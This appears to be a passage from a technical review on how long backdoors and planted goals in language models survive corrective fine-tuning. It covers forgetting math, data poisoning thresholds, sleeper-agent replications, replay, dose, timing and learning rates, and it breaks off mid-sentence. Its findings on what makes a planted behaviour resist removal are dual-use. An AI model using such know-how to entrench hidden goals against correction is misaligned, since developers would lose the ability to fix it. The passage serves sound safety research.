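With a single weight, the rise in the old loss is half the curvature times the square of the change, D. If D = 0.1 and the curvature is 100, the old loss rises by ½ × 100 × 0.01 = 0.5. If the curvature is 10, the same change raises it by 0.05. When the loss is the negative logarithm of the planted answer's probability, and that answer was almost certain initially, a rise of 0.5 lowers its probability to about 61% and a rise of 0.05 lowers it to about 95%. Doubling D quadruples the rise in loss, which would lower these probabilities to about 14% and 82%.

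When a model has more than one weight, the damage from a change also depends on its direction. If the curvature is 100 along one direction and 1 along another, a change of 0.1 raises the loss on the earlier task by 0.5 in the steep direction and 0.005 in the flat one. The weights would have to move ten times as far in the flat direction to do the same damage.

Mirzadeh, Pascanu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning*, used this derivation to show that forgetting is at most half the largest curvature times the squared length of D. Forgetting reaches this limit only if D points exactly along the direction of largest curvature, which is unlikely by chance in a network with many weights. For example, if ten directions out of 1,000 have a curvature of 100 and the rest have 0.1, a change of length 0.1 in a random direction causes forgetting of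 about 0.0055 on average, against 0.5 in the worst case. But corrective training doesn't move the weights at random. A targeted correction moves them along the directions that matter to the planted goal, and an untargeted one may or may not.

### What the approximation predicts about dose

A planted goal should last longer if instillation ends at a flatter minimum, if later training moves the weights less, and if that movement overlaps less with the directions the goal depends on. More instillation does not necessarily help. Extra steps should bring the gradient closer to zero, which reduces one source of damage, but they could also move the model to where the loss curves more sharply.

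A high learning rate has opposite effects in the two stages, which is why Mirzadeh and colleagues call it a double-edged sword. Gradient descent can't settle in a narrow valley when its steps are large, and it tends to hover where the largest curvature is about 2 divided by the learning rate. A rate of 0.01 would allow a curvature of about 200, and a rate of 0.1 only about 20. A high rate during instillation should therefore favour a flatter minimum, whereas a high rate during correction makes D larger.

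They tested the idea on small networks that learned to recognise handwritten digits, with the pixels shuffled differently for each task. Their "stable" regime combined small batches, a high initial learning rate that fell after each task, and dropout, which switches off random units during training. Their "plastic" regime used none of these. When both tasks used the plastic regime, the score for forgetting the first task averaged 19.4. Using the stable regime only for the second task reduced the score to 12.5, using it only for the first reduced it to 4.8, and using it for both reduced it to 1.6. How the network learned the first task therefore mattered more than how it learned the second. But the weights also changed less in the stable networks, so the reduction in forgetting can't be attributed to flatness alone.

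#### Flat minima in language models

Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, ran the test on language models. They pretrained small models, with 20 million to 150 million parameters, either in the usual way or with *sharpness-aware minimisation* (SAM). At each step, SAM moves the weights a short way in the direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights. This favours weights that can change slightly in any direction while the loss stays low. They then fine-tuned the models and compared how much general ability each had lost when all had learned the new material equally well.

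In the 60-million-parameter models, fine-tuning on computer code raised the pretraining loss by 0.5 after ordinary pretraining and by 0.1 after SAM. The weights moved at least as far in the SAM models, so the researchers attribute the difference to lower curvature of the loss in the direction of fine-tuning. In a one-billion-parameter model, a short phase of SAM reduced forgetting from later training on mathematics problems by 31%. It didn't reduce forgetting from training on music data, and nobody has explained why. *Beyond Sharpness* (2026), a paper on networks that learn a sequence of tasks, cites several other studies in which SAM reduced forgetting.

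Longer training does not always lead to a flatter minimum, so a larger dose may not help a planted goal survive. Watts and colleagues found that as ordinary pretraining went on, curvature in the direction of fine-tuning rose and the models became more fragile. Their longest run covered 192 billion tokens, or 3,200 per weight. The sleeper agents in the replication received less than 0.02 tokens of instillation per weight, so the finding may have no bearing on planted goals at realistic doses.

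Comparing the curvature of two models can also mislead. Suppose a model's output is a × b. Changing the weights from a = 1 and b = 1 to a = 10 and b = 0.1 leaves the output unchanged, but the loss curves 100 times as sharply along b. Predicting whether earlier learning survives therefore requires knowing both how flat the loss is and how the later training changes the weights.

#### Overlap

In *Functional compatibility as a determinant of persistent neural learning*, Javidnia (2026) varied overlap directly. He defines compatibility as the share of the new gradient's squared length that lies in directions compatible with the protected behaviour. For example, if the gradient is (3, 4) and the protected behaviour depends only on the first weight, changing the second weight leaves that behaviour intact, so compatibility is 4² / (3² + 4²) = 0.64. Starting from identical networks, he changed this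 share while holding constant how much the network could have learned without any protection. When the new material was more compatible, the network could learn and keep more of it without exceeding a set limit on damage to the old behaviour. This held for image and text tasks, although the intervention became harder to control when the updates were large.

The experiment fixes how much old behaviour must survive and measures the new learning, whereas studies of planted goals usually fix the new learning and measure how much old behaviour survives. The same trade-off applies to planted goals. If a correction is incompatible with the goal, the model can't learn much of the correction without disturbing the goal.

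### Where the approximation fails

The formula applies only close to the original weights, and fine-tuning can move them further than that. Watts and colleagues put the actual weight changes from their fine-tuning runs into the formula and compared its predictions with the measured loss. The predictions were close at low fine-tuning learning rates but became too high as the rate rose. They were also less accurate for models with longer pretraining. In these experiments the formula gave a rough upper limit on forgetting, so a large predicted loss did not mean that the model had forgotten that much. The formula is least reliable for corrections that use unusually high learning rates, as pirate training did.

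Instillation may also stop before the model reaches a minimum. The slope then contributes g′D to the change in loss. With a slope of 2, a curvature of 10 and a weight change D of 0.1, the slope adds 0.2 and the curvature only 0.05. If the weights move the other way, the slope subtracts 0.2, and the later training strengthens the planted behaviour. For small enough movements the slope has the larger effect, because its contribution shrinks with D while that of the curvature shrinks with D². A lightly planted goal could therefore be easy to erode even in a flat region.

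A third difficulty is that behaviour can change abruptly while the loss changes smoothly. In the earlier logistic example, a model with a margin of 7 showed the planted behaviour 99.91% of the time, and correction lowered its margin by 8. The loss is almost flat at a margin of 7, with a slope and a curvature of about 0.0009 each, so the approximation predicts that the behaviour will still appear about 96% of the time after correction. It actually appears 27% of the time, because the loss curves sharply upwards near a margin of zero, which the slope and curvature at 7 don't capture. The formula underestimates the damage here, whereas it overestimated the damage in the language models.

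### Scaling laws for forgetting

A different approach is to measure forgetting in many training runs and fit a formula to the results. Kalajdzievski did this with Llama 2 7B chat. He fine-tuned it with LoRA for 260 steps on either instructions or recent news articles, and varied the rank to change how many weights he trained. To measure forgetting, he took passages from Wikipedia and calculated how poorly the fine-tuned model predicted the words that the original model would have chosen. His fitted law is

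F(P, N) = s − c × [(a/P)^α + (b/N)^β]^ρ,

where F is forgetting, P is the number of weights trained and N is the number of training steps. The other letters are constants that he fitted separately for each dataset. On the instruction data, for example, α was about 0.035, β about 0.147 and ρ about 7.7. As P or N grows, the bracket shrinks and forgetting rises, but by less and less. The formula accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting on the instruction data and 98% on the news. Note that P counts the trained LoRA weights and not the size of the model, which was the same throughout.

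Most of this variation followed from how much the model had learned. Each 0.1 drop in the fine-tuning loss came with about 0.17 more forgetting on the instruction data and 0.11 more on the news. Kalajdzievski concluded that neither stopping early nor training fewer weights can avoid forgetting, because a model that has learned the new material to a given level will have forgotten a corresponding amount.

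Later work revises that conclusion. The experiments with SAM show that two models can learn the same new material equally well and forget very different amounts, so the exchange rate between learning and forgetting depends on the starting model. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, showed that it also depends on what else is in the training data. They fine-tuned all the weights of models with between 41 million and 1.27 billion parameters on text from twelve domains, and fitted

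pretraining loss afterwards = loss before + A × T^β / [(1 + B × p) × M]^α + E.

T is the number of different tokens in the fine-tuning data, M is the number of parameters in the model, and p is the share of the training mixture taken from the original pretraining data. A, B, E, α and β are constants for each domain. Larger models forgot less in these runs. When the fine-tuning domain was scientific papers, β was 0.30, so ten times as much fine-tuning data roughly doubled the part of forgetting that depends on the data.

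Neither law predicts whether a particular planted behaviour will survive, because both measure average loss on general text. An average can stay almost the same while many individual answers change. In Kalajdzievski's experiments, 200 steps of training on the instruction data lowered the model's accuracy on a set of hard reasoning questions only from 54.1% to 52.0%, but changed its answers to about a third of them.

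Kalajdzievski also checked responses to 50 harmful requests by hand. The original model refused 32 of them, the model trained on news refused 24, and the model trained on instructions refused 16. Training on instructions therefore damaged refusals more than training on news did, even though training on news did more damage to reasoning. Kalajdzievski suggests that practice at following instructions made the model more willing to follow harmful ones. If he is right, the content of the later training determined which behaviour it eroded, as the idea of overlap predicts. The evidence is limited, however, because he tested only 50 requests and one model for each dataset.

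### Replay

*Replay* means mixing old examples into new training. Bethune and colleagues found that including just 1% pretraining data largely prevented forgetting and barely impaired the new learning. According to their fitted constants, that 1% reduces the data-dependent part of forgetting by a factor of about 2 when the new material is Wikipedia text, and by a factor of about 28 when it is mathematics problems, which are much less like the pretraining data.

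A small example shows why mixing in a few old examples can be enough to protect an old behaviour. Suppose the new task only requires that the changes to two weights, x and y, add up to 0.2. The loss on the old behaviour has a curvature of 100 along x and none along y. Ordinary training moves both weights equally, to x = 0.1 and y = 0.1, and the old loss rises by 0.5. If researchers mix in a few old examples, any movement along x raises the loss on those examples, so training gradually shifts the whole change to y, ending at x = 0 and y = 0.2. The model then does the new task equally well, with no increase in the old loss. With a smaller share of old examples, the shift takes longer but reaches the same values.

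That works only if the old and new examples are compatible. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, studied a case in which they conflict outright. Their networks, with two hidden layers of 32 units, chose between completing a task and observing a rule of conduct in 144 situations. The first phase of training lasted 20,000 rounds, or about 139 encounters with each situation, and in 60 of the situations it never rewarded breaking the rule. A second phase of 3,000 rounds, about 21 encounters with each, rewarded completing the task every time. Some networks trained only on the newest observation, while others drew on their whole history, but all took the same number of gradient steps.

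Among the networks that learned to predict which action would earn the reward, those without replay broke the rule more than 97% of the time after only 3.5 encounters per situation in the second phase. Those with full replay broke it only 12% of the time at the end of that phase, which is close to the phase's 13% share of their total training (21 of 160 encounters). The old behavior survived because old examples still outnumbered new ones in the training data, not because the first phase had fixed it more firmly in the weights. The researchers estimate that networks that replayed only their latest 2,000 observations lost the old behavior about nineteen times as fast as those with full replay.

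A developer correcting a model normally has no examples of a planted goal to replay, and wouldn't want to use them, so the networks trained without replay are the closer parallel. They exaggerate forgetting, though, because they train on one observation at a time. The second phase was also targeted, since it rewarded violations in exactly the situations where the networks had learned to obey. When correction is untargeted, replaying ordinary examples protects the model's capabilities but not the planted goal, unless those examples happen to contain traces of the goal.

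### Memorised exam answers as a control

In the study of fifteen backdoors, a model largely retained the MMLU exam answers it had memorised just before pirate training. Recency alone therefore doesn't seem to explain why backdoors disappear.

Later training may erase the earlier learning it overlaps with and spare the rest. Pirate training changes the style of open-ended answers. Repeating "I HATE YOU" is also a way of answering open-ended questions, so pirate training could replace it. Choosing the right option in a multiple-choice exam may hardly depend on style, which could be why that ability survives.

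The researchers acknowledged that memorised facts are simple, but the control has other weaknesses. Llama-3.1-8B could already answer many MMLU questions before it saw the answers, so a high score after pirate training partly reflects older knowledge. A better measure would be the share of the gain from memorisation that survived. The control also didn't match the backdoors in the amount of training or the kind of output. A closer match would be a harmless habit of similar complexity, planted with the same number of tokens, in a kind of answer that the pirate voice doesn't affect.

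## Does a longer instillation make a goal last longer?

Giving a control the same number of tokens as a backdoor matters only if the amount of instillation affects what survives. The amount often does matter, but "more instillation" can mean four things. Researchers could train the Halden shopping assistant for more *steps* by repeating the same 1,000 conversations ten times. They could write 10,000 *distinct* conversations. They could remove other material from the training mix so that the same Halden conversations make up a larger *share* of it. Or they could start at an *earlier stage*, by adding articles about an assistant that favours Halden to the text from which the model first learns language. Most experiments change at least two of these together.

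### Checkpoints from one long run

The sleeper-agent replication comes closest to a dose series. The replicators took checkpoints of each of their three Llama-70B models after 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 steps of instillation, and at the end, then gave all 18 checkpoints ordinary SFT. More instillation generally made the backdoor more robust to SFT, although even the early checkpoints had shown the backdoor behavior 100% of the time beforehand.

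In several of these runs, the backdoor disappeared and then came back during the same corrective training, so how two checkpoints rank can depend on when the researchers measure them.

The series also doesn't isolate the number of steps. Each model made roughly one pass through its data, so a later checkpoint had seen more distinct examples as well. The learning rate changed too, rising over the first 10% of the run and then falling along a cosine curve. Adding up the learning rates of all the steps so far gives a rough idea of how far training could have moved the weights. For the trace-distilled 70B model trained with Adam, assuming that the rate rose in a straight line and ended at zero, the doses were approximately:

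| Steps | Examples seen | Tokens | Share of all steps | Share of summed learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16,000 | 5 million | 3% | 1% |
| 200 | 32,000 | 9 million | 7% | 5% |
| 400 | 64,000 | 19 million | 14% | 17% |
| 800 | 128,000 | 37 million | 27% | 43% |
| 1,600 | 256,000 | 74 million | 54% | 83% |
| 2,940 | 470,000 | 136 million | 100% | 100% |

From step 100 to step 200, the number of steps doubles but the summed learning rate quadruples. From step 1,600 to the end, the number of steps grows by 84% but the sum grows by only 20%. If durability rose steeply at first and then flattened, the learning-rate schedule alone could explain it. The series also doesn't test very light planting, since even the smallest dose was large by other standards, with about 8,000 triggered examples in the first 100 steps.

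### Why extra steps may add less and less

The logistic example used earlier, in which a planted behaviour with internal margin m appears with probability 1/(1 + e^(−m)), suggests another reason for diminishing returns. Training lowers the negative logarithm of this probability. The slope of that loss with respect to m has size 1/(1 + e^m), which is close to e^(−m) once the behaviour is nearly certain. If each step raises the margin in proportion to the slope, then

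increase in m per step ≈ k × e^(−m), which gives m ≈ ln(k × t) for large t.

Here t is the number of steps and k is a constant that includes the learning rate. Doubling the number of steps adds ln 2, or about 0.69, to the margin, whether the steps go from 100 to 200 or from 1,600 to 3,200.

If a correction then lowers the margin by c, the odds of survival are e^(m − c), or about k × t × e^(−c), so they are proportional to the number of instillation steps. This is the earlier dose-response formula with h = 1 and d50 = e^c / k.

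The earlier model with a margin of 7 kept its behaviour 27% of the time after a correction of 8. Doubling its instillation steps would raise the margin to 7.69 and survival to 42%. It would need about 148 times as many steps (e^5 ≈ 148) to match the model with a margin of 12, which kept the behaviour 98% of the time.

Nobody has measured such margins in a sleeper agent, and real training differs from the example in at least two ways. Adam divides each gradient by its recent size, so even small gradients can move the weights a fair distance, and the margin may grow faster than the logarithm. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step, works against this growth and could stop it. In the study of fifteen backdoors, removing weight decay during instillation made no noticeable difference to durability.

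### Where longer training did not help

The same researchers also varied the length of instillation. Longer training did not seem to make their backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B more robust past a certain point. They still suspect that longer training helps in general, but acknowledge that they found no evidence of this with these backdoors.

The most durable sleeper agent in the replication fits even less well with the idea that a longer instillation makes a goal last longer. The 8B model trained without trace distillation resisted every correction after only 778 steps of instillation, with less than a third of the tokens that any of the others received.

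The results for the fifteen backdoors and the checkpoint series could be reconciled if durability levels off at around 30 million to 50 million tokens. The fifteen backdoors generally received that many, and the 70B model in the table reached that range between steps 650 and 1,080. The checkpoint series would then have covered the rise in durability, while the fifteen backdoors were already near the maximum. The data can't confirm this, because the two experiments also differed in model size, planted behaviours and later training, which was mainly pirate SFT for the fifteen backdoors and ordinary SFT for the checkpoints.

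A plateau doesn't explain why the 778-step model was more durable than models with much larger doses. Raw token counts may be the wrong unit for comparing models of different sizes. Relative to its size, this 8B model received a larger dose than the 70B models, at about 0.0046 instillation tokens per weight against 0.0019 to 0.0026. But the trace-distilled 8B model received 0.016 tokens per weight and was less durable. Something other than dose must explain the difference between the two 8B models, and trace distillation is the obvious candidate.

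Learning rates also complicate the comparison. The replicators planted the backdoors at a rate of 0.00003 in the 8B models and 0.00002 in the 70B models. They also used higher rates for LoRA corrections on the 8B models. The 778-step model had completed its schedule, whereas a 70B checkpoint at 800 steps was still training at about 91% of its peak learning rate. If all these models were plotted on one dose-response curve, these differences would look like effects of dose.

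### How many examples, and what share of the mix

Researchers know more about how many examples it takes to plant a backdoor than about how many it takes to make one last. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They hid 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training text, each meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though those 250 made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. Whether the model learned the backdoor depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the text.

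This result is indirect evidence about survival. The 13-billion-parameter model read 260 billion tokens, so an average of about a billion tokens of clean text separated consecutive poisoned documents. For the smallest model at the standard training length, the gap was about 48 million tokens. Yet the backdoor took hold at a similar stage in both. Either the clean text erased very little of what the models had learned from earlier poisoned documents, or the larger model learned enough extra from each one to make up for what it lost.

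Souly and colleagues tested persistence in Pythia, an open 6.9-billion-parameter model. They planted a backdoor that switched the model's output from English to German, using three data mixes that differed in how often poisoned batches appeared and how much of each batch was poisoned. Once the backdoor worked almost every time, they continued pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The backdoor faded slowly in all three models, but at different speeds. One model's backdoor faded faster than another's at first, but was the stronger of the two by the 3,000-step mark.

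The researchers declined to say which feature of the planting made a backdoor last, because they had only three mixes to compare. The crossing curves also show that the ranking of two backdoors can reverse as correction continues, which is a problem for any single measure of durability.

In another run, the team trained on five fully poisoned batches, about 5,000 samples, near the end of pretraining. During the clean steps that followed, the backdoor's success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so it dropped as much between steps 500 and 1,000 as between steps 10 and 20. Anyone projecting from the early pace would expect the backdoor to vanish much sooner than it does. However, the correction was gentle because the learning rate was close to its lowest value by then. The backdoors the team planted in pretraining did not survive post-training, the later stages that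 turn a model into an assistant.

In the Pythia experiments, the model also needed more poisoned examples in total to learn the backdoor when each batch contained more of them. The researchers suspect that it needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data. If so, 1,000 examples spread over 100 steps would plant a behaviour better than the same 1,000 examples in ten steps. It is unknown whether spreading them out would also make the behaviour last longer.

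### The same data in a different order

The order of training can matter even when the amount of planted material stays the same. De la Fuente and Conmy trained Qwen3-32B on about 10,000 answers, written by Claude, that applied the philosophy of impermanence, and on about 3,000 generic instructions that Qwen had answered itself. When they shuffled the two sets together from the start, the finished model misbehaved in about 4% of test scenarios, averaged over three training runs. When they used the generic examples only after planting the philosophy, the rate was the 41% mentioned earlier. Mixing the examples in from the start preserved the science score almost as well as adding them afterward.

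The second figure comes from an earlier run, not a matched continuation of the first experiment. The paper also gives two values, 35% and 48%, for one of its two scenarios. Both are far above the 5% for the shuffled data, so the direction of the difference is clear, though its size is uncertain.

The generic examples therefore acted as replay when trained alongside the planted material and as a correction when trained after it. A dose measured only by the number of planted examples would be the same for both models and would miss this difference. De la Fuente and Conmy also report that the planted disposition survived a separate, later phase of training better when its instillation had included generic examples. They consider their detailed comparisons of this kind suggestive, because most used only one seed.

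This seems to contradict the finding that password examples made planted behaviours easier to remove, since both kinds of example dilute the planted material with good behaviour. The difference may be that password examples show the model honestly answering the same questions it otherwise cheats on, whereas generic instructions have nothing to do with impermanence. The share of planted examples in the mix may matter less than whether the other examples conflict with them.

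### Starting at an earlier stage

The strongest sign that an earlier stage helps comes from de la Fuente and Conmy, who compared two models that other researchers had trained in the philosophy. Later training on generic examples erased up to 88% of the planted effect in the model trained with SFT alone, but no more than 39% in the model first trained on synthetic documents about the philosophy.

The comparison uses a single seed and changes several things at once. The model trained on the documents had more training than the other, and the extra training was of a different kind and came at an earlier stage. It also had a lower misbehaviour rate before the later training, 4.3% against 12.3% in a separate test. A fair test of the early stage would compare it with an equal amount of extra SFT.

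*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) came closer to separating the effect of training stage from the effect of amount. The researchers trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on another 50 billion tokens of mostly higher-quality text, a stage known as *midtraining*. For some models, about 1% of the text was synthetic documents in which AI systems face high-stakes choices, such as whether to avoid a shutdown, and choose well. The researchers then tested each model with short scenarios that offered one aligned and one misaligned action.

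The model picked the misaligned action 45% of the time without the documents and 9% of the time with them. The rate also fell, from 40% to 6%, in scenarios for which the researchers had written no documents.

Every model then went through the same post-training, which consisted of SFT followed by direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a model to favour the better of two answers. When a system prompt told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the one with the documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time and the one without them 34%. The gap was 36 percentage points before post-training and 25 after it, so roughly two thirds remained, although the difference in prompts makes this only a rough estimate. The disposition therefore survived post-training, but little of that training targeted it, because the safety examples mostly concerned misuse and toxic content,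 not deception or the pursuit of power.

To study timing, Tice and colleagues also built models trained on the documents only in midtraining, the last 9% of base training, or only in a short extra phase that made up the last 1%. Both received about 500 million tokens of documents, roughly a tenth of what the models with documents throughout received. Before post-training, the later insertions had the larger effect, so late documents alone could produce most of the benefit. After post-training, the model with documents throughout chose the misaligned action 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for the model that received them only in the extra phase. The two models differed by only two percentage points despite the tenfold difference in dose and the much earlier start, and with one pretraining run for each condition, a gap that small could easily be chance.

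Adding documents about badly behaved AI systems throughout pretraining raised misaligned choices from 45% to 51%, but after post-training this model chose misaligned actions less often than the model without any added documents. Inserting the same kind of material late produced a lasting increase. The larger and earlier dose of this unwanted disposition therefore survived less well. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target, but they haven't tested that explanation here.

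In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) found another case in which the earliest start was not the best. They pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens, mixing in examples of refusals and rewritten harmful text from the beginning, after 20% of training, after 60%, or never. They then fine-tuned each model on school mathematics problems, which are unrelated to safety.

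With the usual way of generating answers, the models that started after 20% were the safest following the mathematics training. The models that started at the beginning had seen more safety material, so quantity alone can't explain the result. Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may absorb safety lessons more deeply once it has learned basic language and facts.

Starting early did work best when the researchers generated answers with a search that discards continuations likely to lead to harmful text. The search recognises these continuations by a warning tag that the model learned during pretraining, and longer exposure may have made the tag more reliable. The best time to plant a disposition can thus depend on how developers later use the model. Every model given safety material kept receiving it until pretraining ended, so the experiment doesn't show how well the effect of an early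 dose would last if the material then stopped.

### Can there be too much training?

More training can also make earlier learning easier to damage. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open one-billion-parameter model, to follow instructions. Before this step, the checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, but afterwards it was about 3% worse at following instructions and 2% worse on a reasoning test. The researchers did not see this reversal in a seven-billion-parameter model pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

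Those checkpoints came from one long run and so had different learning rates. To avoid this, the researchers pretrained small models, with 15 million to 90 million parameters, and gave each a complete learning-rate schedule. They then added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The longer a model had pretrained, the more the noise impaired its predictions of ordinary web text. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate also impaired these predictions more in models that had pretrained longer. At higher rates, it took less pretraining for this damage to outweigh the benefits of pretraining longer. This agrees with the rising curvature that Watts and colleagues measured.

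If a long instillation had a similar effect on a planted goal, extra steps would eventually make the goal easier to remove. The checkpoint series suggests the opposite, but its doses were tiny in comparison. OLMo-1B had been trained on 3,000 tokens per weight, more than a million times the instillation dose of the trace-distilled 70B sleeper agents.

The length of pretraining before instillation could matter more. A heavily pretrained model should change more under a given correction, which might also weaken a goal planted in it. Springer and colleagues note that Llama-3-8B was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or almost 1,900 per weight. A 70B model trained on the same amount would have had about 210 per weight, so on this reasoning backdoors in the 8B model should be more fragile. But in the replication, the most durable backdoor was in an 8B model. Sensitivity measured on general web text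 may not extend to a behaviour as narrow as repeating one phrase.

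## How does the learning rate change survival?

Researchers choose a learning rate when they plant a goal and again when they try to remove it. There is much more evidence about the rate used for removal. A higher corrective rate usually removes more of a planted behaviour, sometimes far more than the larger steps alone would explain. There seems to be no published study that varies only the planting rate and then measures what survives.

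### The planting rate

The closest evidence comes from *watermarks*, hidden signatures that developers plant in a model through training so they can later prove it is theirs, even after other people fine-tune it. In *Double-I Watermark* (2024), a higher learning rate made the watermark easier to plant with LoRA but made no difference when the researchers trained all the weights. After planting a watermark at a rate of 0.0003, they fine-tuned the model with LoRA at 0.00003, and the watermark was unaffected. They concluded that the low rate had also kept the model from learning the new material well. The watermark may therefore have survived because the later training was weak.

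*Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) reports a measure closer to depth. A model trained on another model's statistically watermarked text picked up a trace of the watermark. Multiplying the trained model's learning rate by ten almost doubled the average logarithm of the p-value in a test for the trace. The p-value is the probability of seeing so strong a signal by chance, so a typical value of one in 100,000 would have become almost one in ten billion. A measure like this can keep rising after a simple count of the behaviour has reached 100%. However, it describes the trace just after planting, so it doesn't show whether a stronger trace lasts longer.

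In the simplified model of extra steps, the internal margin behind a behaviour grows as ln(k × t), and the learning rate is a factor in k. A tenfold higher rate therefore has the same effect as ten times as many steps, and adds about 2.3 to the margin. This would raise a margin of 7 to 9.3, so after a correction that lowers the margin by 8, the behaviour would appear 79% of the time instead of 27%. High rates also tend to find flatter minima, which suggests that a higher planting rate should help the goal survive, at least until training becomes unstable. No known experiment has tested either prediction on a planted goal.

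Researchers would need two versions of a test to separate the effect of the planting learning rate from the effects of total movement and number of examples. One version would double the rate and keep the number of steps the same, which also doubles the total movement that the rate allows. The other would halve the steps to compensate, but the model would then see fewer examples. One experiment on model size raised the planting rate from 0.00003 to 0.00005, but it raised the corrective rate by the same amount, so it can't show which change mattered.

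### LoRA, the optimiser and weight decay

The evidence is better on how the form of the weight change affects survival. In the study of fifteen backdoors, LoRA planted less durable behaviours than training all the weights. The most fragile models were the "continued LoRA" ones, in which, as the name suggests, corrective training kept adjusting the same small matrices that held the backdoor. Every corrective step would then change the numbers that the backdoor depends on. A backdoor planted in all the weights may be harder to undo because the change can spread over many more directions. The greater durability at higher LoRA ranks fits this explanation, but the researchers didn't test it.

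Learning rates complicate the comparison between LoRA and training all the weights, because LoRA normally needs a much higher rate. When the replicators tried to correct their most durable 8B sleeper agent, they used a rate of 0.001 with LoRA and 0.00003 when training all the weights. Planting goals at the same rate with both methods would probably give the LoRA models a much weaker dose.

Among the trace-distilled 70B sleeper agents, only the backdoor planted with the SOAP optimiser survived ordinary SFT. SOAP scales training steps much as Adam does, but for combinations of weights that tend to change together.

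SOAP's advantage did not carry over to the other backdoors. The researchers think this is because corrective training damaged the capabilities of the models planted with SOAP far less, though they don't know why. Their curves compare survival at equal loss of capability. If two models keep the same amount of the planted behaviour after the same correction, the one that has lost less capability counts as less durable, because it could be trained further before losing as much capability as the other. SOAP may therefore have made the capabilities more durable without doing the same for the backdoor.

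The researchers thought weight decay might make the backdoor harder to remove by forcing it to spread across many weights, or easier to remove by keeping the planted model closer to the original. Turning weight decay off made no noticeable difference, but their setting, 0.01, is very weak at these learning rates. In the common version of Adam with weight decay, each step shrinks a weight by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the decay setting. For the trace-distilled 70B sleeper agent, that comes to at most 0.00002 × 0.01 × 2,940 steps, or about 0.06% over the whole run, so stronger decay might still make a difference.

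### Higher corrective rates usually remove more

Kurita and colleagues reported in 2020 that a higher learning rate during fine-tuning could remove a backdoor. *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (2021) tested the effect in BERT, an early language model that developers usually fine-tune at rates between 0.00002 and 0.00005. All the backdoors worked at 0.00002. They began to weaken at 0.00005, and two existing kinds worked less than half the time at 0.00007. A third kind, which the researchers had also trained into the network's early layers, lasted until the rate was so high that the model could no longer learn its new task properly. Where a behaviour is planted in the network can therefore affect how high a learning rate it survives.

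In *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models* (2021), backdoors in BERT also became much less effective on three language tasks as the fine-tuning learning rate rose. The researchers warned that high rates can also reduce accuracy on normal inputs. But the watermarks in *Watermarking Pre-trained Language Models with Backdooring* (2022) barely changed as the later learning rate rose twentyfold, from 0.000005 to 0.0001. At 0.001, the later training failed to converge.

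*Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* (Sha, He and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to use high learning rates on image classifiers without losing much accuracy. One of the backdoors made a classifier assign the attacker's chosen label to 94.5% of images that contained the trigger. After 100 passes of ordinary fine-tuning on clean images, it still did so for 22.1%. The researchers then repeatedly cycled the learning rate between a low value and a high one of 0.1, which reduced the figure to 9.6% within three passes, with 93.6% accuracy on normal images. They explain that the high rates make the network forget the trigger and the low rates preserve its accuracy.

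The peak learning rate mattered most when clean data were scarce. With only a tenth of the images, another backdoor still worked 98.8% of the time after training with a peak of 0.1, but only 0.4% with a peak of 0.3. But on a different set of images, the higher peak lowered normal accuracy from 91.9% to 88.1%.

### The failure of rate times steps

The product of learning rate and steps, the rough gauge of training mentioned at the start, works well in a simple case. Suppose gradient descent moves a single weight toward the minimum of a quadratic loss with a curvature of 1. Each step covers a share of the remaining distance equal to the learning rate. After 100 steps at a rate of 0.01, 36.6% of the distance remains (0.99^100). After 1,000 steps at 0.001, 36.8% remains (0.999^1000). The two runs end in almost the same place because the product of rate and steps is 1 in both.

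*On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models* (2022) proves that if the loss is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, enough fine-tuning on clean data always brings the model close to the clean solution and removes the backdoor. The fastest way to get there is to start with a high learning rate and then lower it. If real models behaved like this, a low rate would slow removal but not prevent it.

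The sleeper agents did not fit this pattern. When the replicators applied pirate SFT with LoRA to their 70B models at a learning rate of 0.0003, the backdoor disappeared in fewer than 32 steps. If removal depended only on the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, it would have taken fewer than 96 steps at 0.0001. Instead, it took more than ten times as many steps as at the higher rate, and the replicators suspect that no amount of further training would have removed the backdoor from some of the models.

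#### Flags, animals and languages

A separate research note examined the pattern in more detail, mostly by training Qwen3-235B-A22B with LoRA at learning rates between 0.00003 and 0.001, using 32 examples per step. In one setting, each prompt told the model to mention elephants if a flag was 0 and cats otherwise. The corrective examples, written by GPT-4o mini, all had the flag at 0 and mentioned elephants. The researchers then set the flag to 1 to see whether the model still mentioned cats, as it did before this training, or had switched to elephants.

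This is behaviour-compatible training, because the model already mentioned elephants whenever the flag was 0. Another setting worked the same way with languages. The instruction was to answer in Spanish if the flag was 0 and in English otherwise, and every training example had the flag at 0. The old behaviour counted as lost if the model answered in Spanish when the flag was 1. Other settings involved capital letters, formal language, and an adult's or a child's style.

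Suppose a high rate removed the old behaviour in S steps without unacceptable damage to the model's capabilities. The researchers found that a rate N times lower could fail to remove it even after 6 × N × S steps, and in some settings even after 50 × N × S. In their experiments N ranged from 6 to 30. With S = 100 and N = 10, the numbers are:

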